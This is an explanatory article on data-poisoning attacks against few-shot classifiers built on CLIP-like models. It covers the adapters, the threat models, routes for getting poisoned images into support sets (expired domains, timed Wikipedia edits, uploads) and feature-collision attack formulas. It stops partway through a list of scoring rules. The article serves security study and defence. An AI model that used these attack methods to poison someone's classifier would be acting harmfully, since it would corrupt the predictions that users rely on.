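# Poisoning attacks on few-shot classifiers built on CLIP, GraphCLIP and similar models

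## How do CLIP and GraphCLIP classify from a few labelled examples?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021, converts pictures and text into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar lists. GraphCLIP does the same for networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. A user can turn either model into a classifier without training a new network. The class names are enough to start with, and a handful of labelled examples per class usually makes the classifier more accurate.

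The labelled examples often come from sources the user does not control. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a user who downloads a few images per class from the internet. In a poisoning attack, someone alters some of those images beforehand, which can change what the finished classifier predicts. The attack's success depends partly on how the classifier uses its examples. Some methods build the classifier from the examples alone, while others also use the class names, which an attacker who can only alter the examples cannot change.

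### Two encoders and one space

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called its embedding. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) call a pre-trained model a "language-empowered foundation model" if it has one encoder for images or graphs and another for text, and both encoders output embeddings in the same vector space. In CLIP, the image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer that accepts up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

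Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness in this space, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formulas below assume that every embedding has been scaled to length one, which makes cosine similarity equal to the dot product.

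CLIP's developers trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. The training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn from matched pairs set against mismatched ones. As *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) lays out, a batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ possible combinations of an image and a caption, and the training procedure computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of image $i$ and caption $j$ for all of them. Only $N$ of the combinations are true pairs. For image $i$ the loss is

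$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number, the temperature, which the model also learns. The loss falls when the similarity of the true pair rises or when the similarity to the other captions drops. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images. Nobody has to sort the images into classes for this, since the captions do the work of labels.

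GraphCLIP uses a graph encoder in place of CLIP's image encoder and is trained on graph-text pairs. The graph encoder takes a node and the part of the network around it, such as a paper and the papers linked to it by citations. The rest works as in CLIP, so the formulas in this section hold for both models.

The original CLIP is no longer the strongest model of its kind. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several successors, including MetaCLIP, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, which belongs to a family of encoders introduced in 2025. These models all have the same two-encoder design as CLIP, but changes in training data, training objective and size have changed the quality of the embeddings. Most research on poisoned support sets still uses the original CLIP.

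### Classifying with names alone

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples at all. The user writes a sentence for each class, typically "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and passes the sentences through the text encoder. This gives one text embedding $t_c$ for each class $c$. The image to classify, the test input (many papers call it the query), goes through the image encoder and yields an embedding $f$. The prediction is the class whose text embedding is most similar:

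$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; f^\top t_c .$$

The user can compute class probabilities with the same softmax as in training, replacing the captions with the classes. Small gaps in similarity can then produce confident predictions. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, a class whose similarity to the test input is 0.28 comes out about 55 times as probable as one whose similarity is 0.24.

Small changes to the wording of the sentence can noticeably affect accuracy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. Specialised images need wording that suits them, such as "satellite photo" for pictures taken from above. Even after long tuning, the user can't be sure that no better sentence exists.

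### Adding a support set

Supplying labelled examples is the alternative to more careful wording. These examples make up the task's support set. A task with $C$ classes and $K$ examples per class is called a $C$-way $K$-shot task and has $CK$ support examples.

The number of labelled examples varies widely between studies. Work on certified defences, which come with a proof of how much poisoning they withstand, tends to use small tasks, such as a 5-way 10-shot task with 50 support examples. Work on the accuracy of CLIP mostly follows a benchmark of 11 image collections that Zhou and colleagues used, with 1 to 16 examples per class. ImageNet, one of the 11, has 1,000 classes, so its 16-shot version has 16,000 labelled images. The same number of poisoned examples is therefore a much larger share of the data in the 5-way task than in 16-shot ImageNet.

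An adapter is a small classifier or module that the user fits on top of the foundation model with the support set, without changing the weights of either encoder. The $i$-th support example has embedding $f_i$ and label $y_i$. An attacker who tampers with the support set can change $f_i$ by altering the image, and in some scenarios can also change $y_i$. The attacker cannot change the text embedding $t_c$, because it depends only on the text encoder, the class name and the sentence around it. Five adapters appear often in the poisoning literature, and they combine $f_i$, $y_i$ and $t_c$ in different ways.

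**ProtoNet** averages. For each class the user computes a prototype, the mean embedding of that class's support examples, and assigns the test input to the nearest one:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c \;\lVert f - p_c\rVert_2 .$$

Wang and colleagues pick the class whose prototype $p_c$ has the smallest squared distance to $f$, while Lai and colleagues pick the class with the largest dot product $f^\top p_c$. The squared distance equals $\lVert f\rVert^2 - 2f^\top p_c + \lVert p_c\rVert^2$. Since $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, the two rules can disagree only when the prototypes differ in length, which happens when the examples of one class resemble each other more than those of another. Both rules build the classifier entirely from the support set and use the class names only to label the output. Each example has a weight of $1/K$ in its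 prototype whatever the test input is, so in a 5-shot task one altered image accounts for a fifth of its class's prototype.

**Linear probing** also ignores the text encoder. The user trains a linear classifier on the embeddings, with a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class, and predicts

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; (w_c^\top f + b_c).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the classifier gives to each support example's label. Each example influences every class, because the probabilities must sum to one. Zero-shot CLIP has the same linear form, but *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) notes that it takes its class weights from the text encoder, whereas a linear probe learns them from scratch. With fifty examples in 512 dimensions, the size used in a common version of CLIP,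 many boundaries will usually separate the classes perfectly, and a small change to a few points can change which one training finds.

**Tip-Adapter** keeps the support examples and looks them up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, store the embedding of every support example next to its label in what they call a cache. For a new test input the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = f^\top t_c \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(1 - f^\top f_i)\big).$$

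The first term is the zero-shot score, which comes from the class names. The second is a vote among the support examples of class $c$, each weighted by its closeness to the test input. $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls as the similarity decreases. With $\beta = 5$, an example has a weight of 1 if its embedding coincides with that of the test input, about 0.37 at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and only about 0.08 at 0.5. So unlike in ProtoNet, an example's influence depends on the test input and can range from decisive to almost nil.

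The number $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Zhang and colleagues recommend a large value when the task is far from CLIP's pre-training data, since the class names are then less informative. Users pick $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying several values on a further set of labelled images, the validation set. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) applies Tip-Adapter to six kinds of event that a fibre-optic sensor can register. For each support set it draws, it tries six values of $\alpha$ and six of $\beta$ and keeps the pair with the best validation accuracy. The classifier therefore depends on the validation images as well as on the support set and the class names. If the validation images come from the same untrusted source as the support set, they need the same scrutiny.

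The basic version of Tip-Adapter only stores embeddings and involves no training, although Lai and colleagues list it among the methods that train a linear model. A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, starts from the stored embeddings and adjusts them by gradient descent, keeping the labels and both encoders fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' 16-shot experiments on ImageNet, Tip-Adapter reached 62.0% and Tip-Adapter-F 65.5%, compared with 60.3% for zero-shot CLIP. In the trained version, a poisoned example can affect predictions both through its own stored embedding and by contributing to the loss used to adjust all the others.

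**LP++** adds the class names to a linear probe. In the form that Lai and colleagues give, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = f^\top (w_c + \alpha_c t_c).$$

The vector $w_c$ works as a trained prototype, which Bensaid and colleagues initialized at the mean of the class's support embeddings when they reimplemented the method. The text embedding $t_c$ is fixed, so an attacker cannot change it, but the user fits its weight $\alpha_c$ on the support set together with $w_c$. Poisoned examples could therefore in principle lower $\alpha_c$ and make the classifier rely less on the class name. In Tip-Adapter, poisoned support examples cannot change $\alpha$ as long as the user sets it without using the support set.

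**CoOp** (Context Optimization) goes furthest in this direction. It is a form of prompt learning, and Zhou and colleagues devised it to replace the hand-written sentence. The words around the class name give way to $M$ free vectors, by default 16, which need not correspond to any real word:

$$\text{prompt}_c = [V]_1 [V]_2 \cdots [V]_M [\text{class name}_c].$$

The text encoder $g$ turns this prompt into a text embedding, and the prediction is the class with the largest cosine similarity between $f$ and $g(\text{prompt}_c)$. The vectors start out random. The user then trains them on the support set with the cross-entropy loss, backpropagating through the frozen text encoder. At test time CoOp works like zero-shot classification, without stored images or visual prototypes, but tampering with the support set can still affect it because every text embedding depends on that set. Only the tokens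 of the class name stay fixed. In the standard version all classes share the same $M$ vectors, so an altered picture of a dog also changes the embedding for "cat". A second version learns separate vectors for each class, which Zhou and colleagues found useful on some tasks with very similar classes.

### What the examples add

A support set improves accuracy most clearly on images for which web captions offer little help. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs sorted by land use, the original CLIP gets 47.5% right from the class names alone. With 16 labelled examples per class, CoOp reaches 83.5% to 85.0%, depending on the number of context vectors, according to the comparison in *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters*. In the same comparison, zero-shot CLIP gets 86.1% on Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes,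 and 16-shot CoOp gets 84.2% to 85.1%, so the examples made accuracy slightly worse.

The zero-shot baseline there is the 2021 CLIP, and a better encoder might make some of the gain unnecessary. The averages that Bensaid and colleagues report over the 11 datasets give a fair idea of how much. PE-Core-L is a large version of PE-Core, and DINOv3 is an image encoder without a matching text encoder. TASP is Bensaid and colleagues' own adapter, a linear probe that treats each class name as an additional training example and penalises weights that are far from those of the zero-shot classifier.

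| Encoder and method | No examples | 1 per class | 4 per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 65.1% | | | |
| CLIP, linear probe | | 45.8% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| CLIP, CoOp | | 67.6% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| CLIP, Tip-Adapter-F | | 70.9% | 75.6% | 80.7% |
| PE-Core-L, zero-shot | 83.8% | | | |
| PE-Core-L, Tip-Adapter | | 84.5% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| PE-Core-L, LP++ | | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
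| PE-Core-L, TASP | | 87.1% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3, linear probe | | 62.0% | 78.9% | 86.2% |

The CLIP rows are figures from earlier papers that each tuned differently, while Bensaid and colleagues ran the others themselves under one rule. Differences of about a point between the two groups therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear. The newer encoder with no examples beats the older one with 16 per class. Examples still improve the newer encoder's accuracy from 83.8% to 91.4%, which cuts its errors by nearly half. Collecting a support set is therefore still useful, though there is less reason to do it than in 2021.

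The table also explains why most recent adapters keep the class names in play. With one example per class, a linear probe on CLIP does much worse than the names do by themselves. Bensaid and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Suppose that the images of a class scatter around an unknown centre, and that the text embedding is another noisy reading of the same centre. The best estimate of the centre is then

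$$\hat p_c = \frac{K\,p_c + m\,t_c}{K + m},$$

where $m$, the number of labelled images that the class name is worth, equals the variance of the images around the centre divided by that of the text. The model treats the scatter as equal in all directions, which real embeddings do not obey, so the better guide is the value of $m$ that gave the best accuracy on validation data. It was 4 for CLIP and SigLIP 2 and 8 for PE-Core. For CLIP this puts the text's share of the estimate at 80% with one example per class and at 20% with 16. The remainder comes from the support set, and that remainder is what an attacker has to work with.

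All these scores may overstate how well CLIP-like models classify truly new classes. The benchmark collections have been on the web for years, so the models have probably seen many of their classes in pre-training. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to remove that advantage by damping the weights in CLIP that matter most for the classes under test, then retested the few-shot methods. The accuracy of CoOp, averaged over seven collections and all shot counts, dropped from 71.4% to 15.3%. The procedure probably removes more than CLIP's knowledge of those classes, since zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.035%, below what random guessing should achieve. However, Kravets and colleagues found a similar trend in small CLIP models that they trained from scratch without the classes in question. For a new kind of product or a newly described disease, the class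 name may therefore be worth far fewer than four images, and the classifier will have to rely almost entirely on the support set.

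## How would an attacker get poisoned examples into the support set?

An attacker who wants a CLIP-type classifier to make mistakes can tamper with the pre-training data, the released model, the support set or the test input. Each requires a different kind of access. Someone who publishes photographs on the web may reach the pre-training data without knowing who uses the finished model. A customer who uploads pictures to a classifier can change only the test input. To tamper with the support set, an attacker needs access to the few dozen images that one user picks for one task.

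### Four points of attack

Pre-training data is easy to poison because developers collect it from the web in quantities that nobody can review by hand. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on three million captioned images and found that three planted image-caption pairs could make a model misclassify a chosen photograph as a chosen class 40% of the time. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, planted 35 false captions for each target image and succeeded with 23 of 24 images on one of their two datasets. Such attacks corrupt the encoders for every later user, but the attacker cannot control what those users build.

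Tampering with the released model has a similar effect. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), the places where users may encounter a poisoned model include community fine-tuned copies of CLIP, outsourced training services and closed commercial interfaces. Such a model typically contains a backdoor, so it works normally until an image carries the attacker's trigger pattern. In a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 48.1% said that they fine-tune models from third parties, which exposes them to this risk.

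An attack on the test input alters the image to be classified without interfering with training. Outsiders can do this far more often than they can alter training data. In the same survey, 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders can send inputs to their model, but only 6.6% said that their training data is public. An attacker who can alter the test image has little reason to poison the support set. Poisoning makes more sense when other people supply the test images, or when the attacker's own image must be submitted unaltered.

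Support-set poisoning does not change either encoder, so downloading CLIP from a trustworthy source and checking the file does not protect against it. It affects only classifiers built from the poisoned examples.

### What the attacker knows and can change

Researchers who prove defences safe usually assume an attacker who knows everything. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean support examples, the classification method and all its settings, and the foundation model's weights. They chose the strongest attacker because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against attackers who know less.

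A real attacker can compute CLIP embeddings and test an altered image before releasing it, because OpenAI has published the model's weights. It is much harder to learn which images and which adapter the user will choose. Feature collision also requires having the chosen test input in advance, because the attacker alters a support example so that its embedding is close to that of the test input. This is less of an obstacle when the attacker plans to submit the test image, such as a photograph of a banned product that is meant to pass as a permitted one.

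The poisoning size $T$ is the number of support examples the attacker can change. In a group attack, $T$ is the total for the whole support set, and the attacker can spread the changes over the classes in any way. In an individual attack, the attacker can change $T$ examples in every class, or $CT$ in total for $C$ classes. In a 5-way 10-shot task with $T = 2$, a group attack can alter two images and an individual attack can alter ten. Individual attacks of size $T$ include every group attack of size $T$, so a prediction that withstands all the individual attacks also withstands all the group attacks, but not necessarily the reverse. Lai and colleagues count $T$ over the whole support set, so their figures are comparable only with Wang and colleagues' results for group attacks.

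In both kinds of attack, the number of examples per class stays at $K$ because the user decides how many to take. The attacker can corrupt examples but can't add extra ones to a class, whereas attackers who poison pre-training data do add extra examples.

A poisoned example can be mislabelled or clean-label. A picture of a cat in the "dog" folder is mislabelled, whether the attacker changed the label or swapped the picture, and a user who looks through 50 images will probably notice it. In a clean-label attack, the picture still shows a dog, but the attacker has changed the pixels slightly so that the encoder outputs a different embedding. In the formal threat models of Wang and colleagues and of Lai and colleagues, the attacker can change the $T$ examples in any way, including their labels. In practice, what an attacker can change depends on the attacker's access. The owner of a website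 controls the image, a crowd worker often controls only the label, and someone who publishes a ready-made support set controls both.

### Routes into the support set

MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes data that an attacker corrupts through the supply chain from data that an attacker alters after breaking in. Break-ins are a problem for any computer system, but supply-chain risks are more specific to support sets, and researchers have measured only some of them. They have good evidence on web domains and editable pages, while much of what can be said about search results, crowd labelling and shared support sets is inferred from how people collect images.

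If a user builds the support set by searching for a class name and downloading a few of the pictures, an attacker has to get an image into the results the user looks at, and the user has to pick it. For "dog", the attacker competes with millions of photographs. But a new product or a recently described plant disease may have only a few dozen pictures online, so someone who posts ten more can hold a sizeable share of them. The names of these classes probably also help CLIP least, so the classes that are easiest to poison may be the ones that depend most on the support set.

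An attacker can take over web domains that a dataset already links to. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this attack on the large collections that developers use to pre-train models. Many of these collections are lists of image links and captions, without the image files. The list stays the same after publication, but the owner of each domain controls which images its links return, and a registration lapses when the owner stops paying. In what they call split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired domains that appear in the list. Everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the attacker's images under the original captions.

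The attack is cheap. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in each collection were for sale. For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% in some collections to at least 0.61% in FaceScrub, a 2014 set of celebrity photographs. Older collections tend to be easier targets because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, since it had taken nearly a year to compile.

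Carlini and colleagues also tested whether anyone still downloads these lists. They bought six domains per collection, served no altered images and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left the captions unchanged and trained a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of cases.

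These results don't transfer directly to a support set. A developer who pre-trains on LAION-400M downloads images from the whole list, including any that are poisoned. A few-shot user takes perhaps 50 images, so an attacker who controls 40,000 images gains nothing unless the user picks one of them. An attacker can also use the published LAION list to work out in advance which domains to buy, but few-shot users don't announce which images they will choose.

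The exception is a user who takes support examples from one of these lists. FaceScrub and similar collections attach a person's name to each link, which makes them a convenient source of few-shot examples of faces. FaceScrub also includes a cryptographic hash of each original file, a short fingerprint that would reveal a swapped image, but Carlini and colleagues found that almost no third-party download program checks these hashes. After their warning, the maintainers of six large collections, including LAION-400M, began publishing hashes too. A user who collects new images from the web has no earlier hash to compare them with.

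Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could still poison datasets built from Wikipedia's periodic snapshots. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before the program reaches it, leaving editors little time to revert the change. They conservatively estimate that this would work for 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia didn't limit the rate of edits or ban the attacker. The timing doesn't help against someone who opens a page by hand at an unpredictable moment, because the change has to stay up until then. A clean-label image is more likely to last, since editors have no obvious reason to remove a photograph that shows the right animal.

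User uploads are a more direct route, and someone has already used them to poison data on VirusTotal. People upload suspicious files to this service, and antivirus companies learn from them. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone took a sample of ransomware, generated many variants with a program that rewrites code, and left traces such as an identical compile time. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but the Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study* records that several companies began to classify them as the same ransomware family, and that the uploads poisoned the data for recognising it. This case didn't involve a few-shot image classifier, but an attacker could take the same route against a shop or an app that builds its support set from customers' photographs.

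Some systems are designed to take examples from potential attackers. A face-recognition system may enrol each person from a few photographs that the person supplies, so a dishonest applicant can provide every example of one class without breaking into the system. Classifiers for counterfeit goods or spam images have a similar problem, since the people they are meant to catch produce the examples.

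Crowd labelling can be riskier for small tasks than for large ones. One person can label 50 images in a few minutes and might well get the whole job, whereas a large dataset needs many workers, so one dishonest worker affects only a small part of it. Taking the majority label from three workers per image would stop a single dishonest worker, but not one with several accounts. It also wouldn't stop clean-label poisoning, because honest workers would label the poisoned images correctly.

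Finally, a user can download a support set that someone else put together. An attacker who tampers with that set once affects everyone who reuses it. If the set is a list of links, an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the examples hosted there without altering the published list, as with LAION-400M.

### The odds of drawing poisoned images

A simple calculation shows how much an attacker could achieve by scattering poisoned images and waiting. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a large pool is poisoned, equally in every class, and that a user draws images at random for a 5-way 10-shot task. The chance that at least one of the 50 images is poisoned is

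$$1 - (1-q)^{50}.$$

Half of a class is a useful second threshold. Wang and colleagues' defence, for example, relies on most of a class's examples being clean. The chance that five or more of the ten examples in a given class are poisoned is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, q^{j} (1-q)^{10-j}.$$

| Poisoned share of the pool | At least 1 of 50 images | At least 5 of 10 in a given class |
|---|---|---|
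| 0.01% | 0.5% | less than 1 in $10^{17}$ |
| 1% | 39% | about 1 in 41 million |
| 5% | 92% | about 1 in 16,000 |
| 10% | 99.5% | about 1 in 600 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | almost certain | 62% |

If 1% of a collection is poisoned, a user has about a 40% chance of picking up at least one bad image. That share is more than $1,000 would buy in any of the collections that Carlini and colleagues priced. At 1%, it would take about 40 million draws on average for bad images to make up half of a class. Even at 20%, this would happen only about once in 30 draws.

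Wang and colleagues illustrate an attack in which one altered support example moves a linear classifier's boundary far enough to change a test image's label from "dog" to "cat". But the attacker had prepared that example for that particular test image. A stray poisoned image made for another task, class or target may do little harm, so the 40% overstates the danger to an undefended classifier.

If a user draws the support set from an old list of image links, an attacker could get poisoned examples into it by buying expired domains on the list. At real domain prices, $1,000 would buy control of 0.61% of the images in FaceScrub, and a random draw of 50 would include at least one of the attacker's images about 26% of the time. For LAION-400M, the same budget would buy control of about 0.05% of the images, and the chance would fall to 2.5%.

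The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that poisoned images are spread evenly and drawn independently, because an attacker would rather concentrate them. In a pool with 1,000 equally common classes, an attacker who poisons 0.02% of the whole pool, all in one class, poisons 20% of that class. The chance of capturing half of its support examples then rises to 3.3%. Classes in real collections aren't equally common, and an attacker who buys domains has to take the images they host. Still, Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose domains by the captions of those images.

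Users also tend to take several images from the same place. Suppose that 1% of websites are malicious, that every image on them is poisoned, and that the user takes all ten examples of a class from one website. The chance that the whole class is poisoned is then 1%, around 400,000 times the chance that even half of it would be poisoned if each image were drawn independently. An attacker who needs more than one or two poisoned images in the set is therefore much better off controlling a source that supplies many examples at once, or finding out what a particular user is collecting and targeting that, than relying on chance.

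### How realistic is the threat?

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Wang and colleagues' paper in 2024, but the reviewers expressed concern in their published summary that the threat model "may not be pervasive or realistic on broad settings." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to poison a support set that is small and comes from a trusted source. For example, strangers on the internet are unlikely to be able to poison a set of 50 scans that a hospital took and labeled itself, although an employee could still tamper with them.

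In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders have no access to their training data. That data may still come from public sources that an attacker can alter beforehand. Among these respondents, 47.1% used no public data, while about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. An average risk may therefore be misleading, since many projects use no data that an outsider could alter and a minority rely mostly on such data.

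Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. Most of the poisoning studies they compared with practice assume the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data, but few of their survey respondents reported a share of public data in that range. Few-shot experiments reach such percentages with very few images, because one poisoned example per class is 10% of a 10-shot support set. This makes the attack look easier than it does with a million training images, as long as the attacker can get at the right ones. The survey dates from 2023 and covers all kinds of training data. People who build few-shot classifiers often do so because they lack data of their own, so they may depend on public sources more than the average respondent, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

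Wang et al. and Lai et al. both reply that even a careful user would miss poisoned images in a manual check, because in a clean-label attack the altered image looks the same as the original to a human eye. This is a good argument against the idea that small support sets are safe because someone can inspect every image, though it doesn't address detection by software. It also doesn't explain how an attacker would get the image into the support set, which is the reviewers' main worry.

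Small changes to pixels are also fragile. Yao and colleagues note that images on the web are often compressed or cropped, which can disrupt pixel-level patterns. Carlini and colleagues found that, of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but 1.8 million of these were no longer identical to the original files. An attacker can serve the exact file from their own website but can't count on somebody else's platform to preserve it. They may be able to design changes that survive compression, but they would have to do so while keeping the changes invisible.

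There appears to be no documented case of anyone poisoning the support set of a few-shot classifier outside research. The closest parallel is a case involving VirusTotal. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that poisoning attacks do occur in practice, but respondents seemed more worried about other security problems, such as access control and theft of resources. Carlini and colleagues searched two large collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only suspicious one belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

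The lack of known cases is some evidence that attacks on support sets are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the attacks were easier to notice. A successful clean-label attack may leave only a normal-looking picture and one wrong prediction. Even the best 16-shot classifier in Bensaid and colleagues' comparison mislabels about 9% of its test images without any attacker, so a victim would probably take the wrong prediction for an ordinary mistake.

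## How do a few altered examples change the label of a chosen image?

A few poisoned examples do the most damage when aimed at one test image that the attacker already has. The standard method is feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), three years before CLIP. It was meant for cases such as face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an attacker can't retouch the picture the camera takes but may be able to alter a picture the system uses to learn someone else's face.

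### Feature collision

To make a photograph of a dog come out as "cat", the attacker takes that photograph, $x_{\text{test}}$, and an ordinary picture of a cat, $x_{\text{base}}$. The attacker then searches for a picture $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert E(x)-E(x_{\text{test}})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert x-x_{\text{base}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

$E(x)$ is the image encoder's embedding of $x$. The first term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the new picture and the dog. For embeddings of length one, it equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means a higher similarity. The second term is the squared difference between the pixels of the new picture and the cat. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to appearance. A large $\lambda$ keeps the picture close to the original cat, while a small one allows visible changes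 that bring its embedding closer to the dog's.

If the search succeeds, the picture looks like a cat to people and is correctly labeled "cat", but the encoder gives it almost the same embedding as the dog photograph. The attacker adds this picture to the cat examples and does not change the dog photograph.

Shafahi and colleagues run the search in two alternating steps, starting from the cat. The first step changes the pixels a little in the direction that reduces the embedding distance fastest, which the attacker finds by computing the gradient through the encoder. The second step pulls the result $\hat x$ back towards the original:

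$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat x+\eta\lambda\, x_{\text{base}}}{1+\eta\lambda},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the first step. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, the new picture is about 91% $\hat x$ and 9% the original cat. The attacker can also drop the second term and put a hard limit on the change to each pixel. In one of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments the attack worked just as well when no pixel value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 255.

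A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a common version of CLIP reduces it to 512, so very many pictures must share nearly the same embedding. This doesn't prove that one of them looks like the chosen cat, but it gives the search many candidates. Shafahi and colleagues needed fewer search steps when the base picture had a higher resolution.

### Pushing the true class away

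Feature collision raises the score of the wrong class. The attacker can also lower the score of the correct class, dog, by altering dog examples so that their embeddings lie as far as possible from the test image's. This means maximising $\lVert E(x)-E(x_{\text{test}})\rVert_2$, with or without a limit on how much the picture may change.

Wang and colleagues use this push-away attack against ProtoNet. They make the altered pictures with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the gradient and brings the picture back into the permitted range after each step. They use a cruder method against linear probing, replacing some of the dog pictures with pictures of another class but keeping the label "dog".

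The two attacks require access to different examples. Someone who runs a website full of cat pictures can carry out a feature collision but can't push the dog examples away from the test image. The push-away attack also gives less control over the result, since the test image gets the label of whichever class ranks next. But it may also cause errors on test images the attacker has never seen, because an example that lies far from one dog usually lies far from other dogs too.

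### Why a frozen public encoder helps the attacker

A classifier built on a frozen encoder takes only embeddings as input. In a linear probe, class $c$'s scores for the poisoned picture and the test image differ by $w_c^\top\big(E(x)-E(x_{\text{test}})\big)$, which can't exceed the length of $w_c$ times the distance between the two embeddings. If that distance is tiny, the two pictures get nearly the same scores. Training pushes the probe to classify the poisoned picture as "cat", the label it was given. If the probe does so by a large enough margin, it also classifies the test image, a dog, as "cat".

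Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image classifier, used as a frozen encoder with a new final layer. They trained the layer on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image, and repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 test images. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and accuracy on the other test images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. Training on the poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, which put that image on the side matching its label.

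Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is not typical. They trained a final layer of 2,048 weights on only 1,801 examples, so it could label every training picture correctly, including the poisoned one. A linear probe on CLIP usually has even more freedom to fit its examples, because a few-shot task has far fewer examples than dimensions. However, many users penalize large weights, which may cause the probe to misclassify a training example that is hard to fit.

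The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The early layers adapted to the poisoned picture and moved its embedding back among the other pictures of its class, while the test image's embedding stayed where it was. A single poisoned example failed, but 50 of them, each overlaid with the test image at 30% opacity, worked about 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. *MetaPoison* (2020) later showed that clean-label poisoning can succeed even against networks trained from scratch, though with a different and more elaborate method. A frozen encoder makes the attack easier because fitting the classifier doesn't change the embeddings, so the poisoned example stays close to the test image.

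CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker doesn't need to practise on a substitute network, which usually gives much worse results. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) pointed out that earlier clean-label attacks all required complete knowledge of the victim's network, and set out to design poisoned images that work on unknown networks. The attacker doesn't have to know the other training examples either, and Shafahi and colleagues assumed no knowledge of them.

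### How many examples does it take?

One example out of 1,801 can decide the label a linear probe assigns, but in ProtoNet each example's weight is limited to $1/K$ because ProtoNet averages the $K$ examples of each class.

The following example uses invented similarities to show how much depends on the classifier. Each class has $K = 5$ support examples. Those of the true class have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the test image and those of the rival class 0.70. The attacker can replace a rival example with a poisoned one that has a similarity of 0.99. The table gives the score of the rival class under four rules:

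- the support-example part of Tip-Adapter's score, without the text, at a sharpness of $\beta = 5.5$;
- the mean similarity, which is what ProtoNet's dot-product version computes;
- the median similarity;
- the mean plus the similarity between the test image and the class name, which is 0.28 for the true class and 0.22 for the rival.

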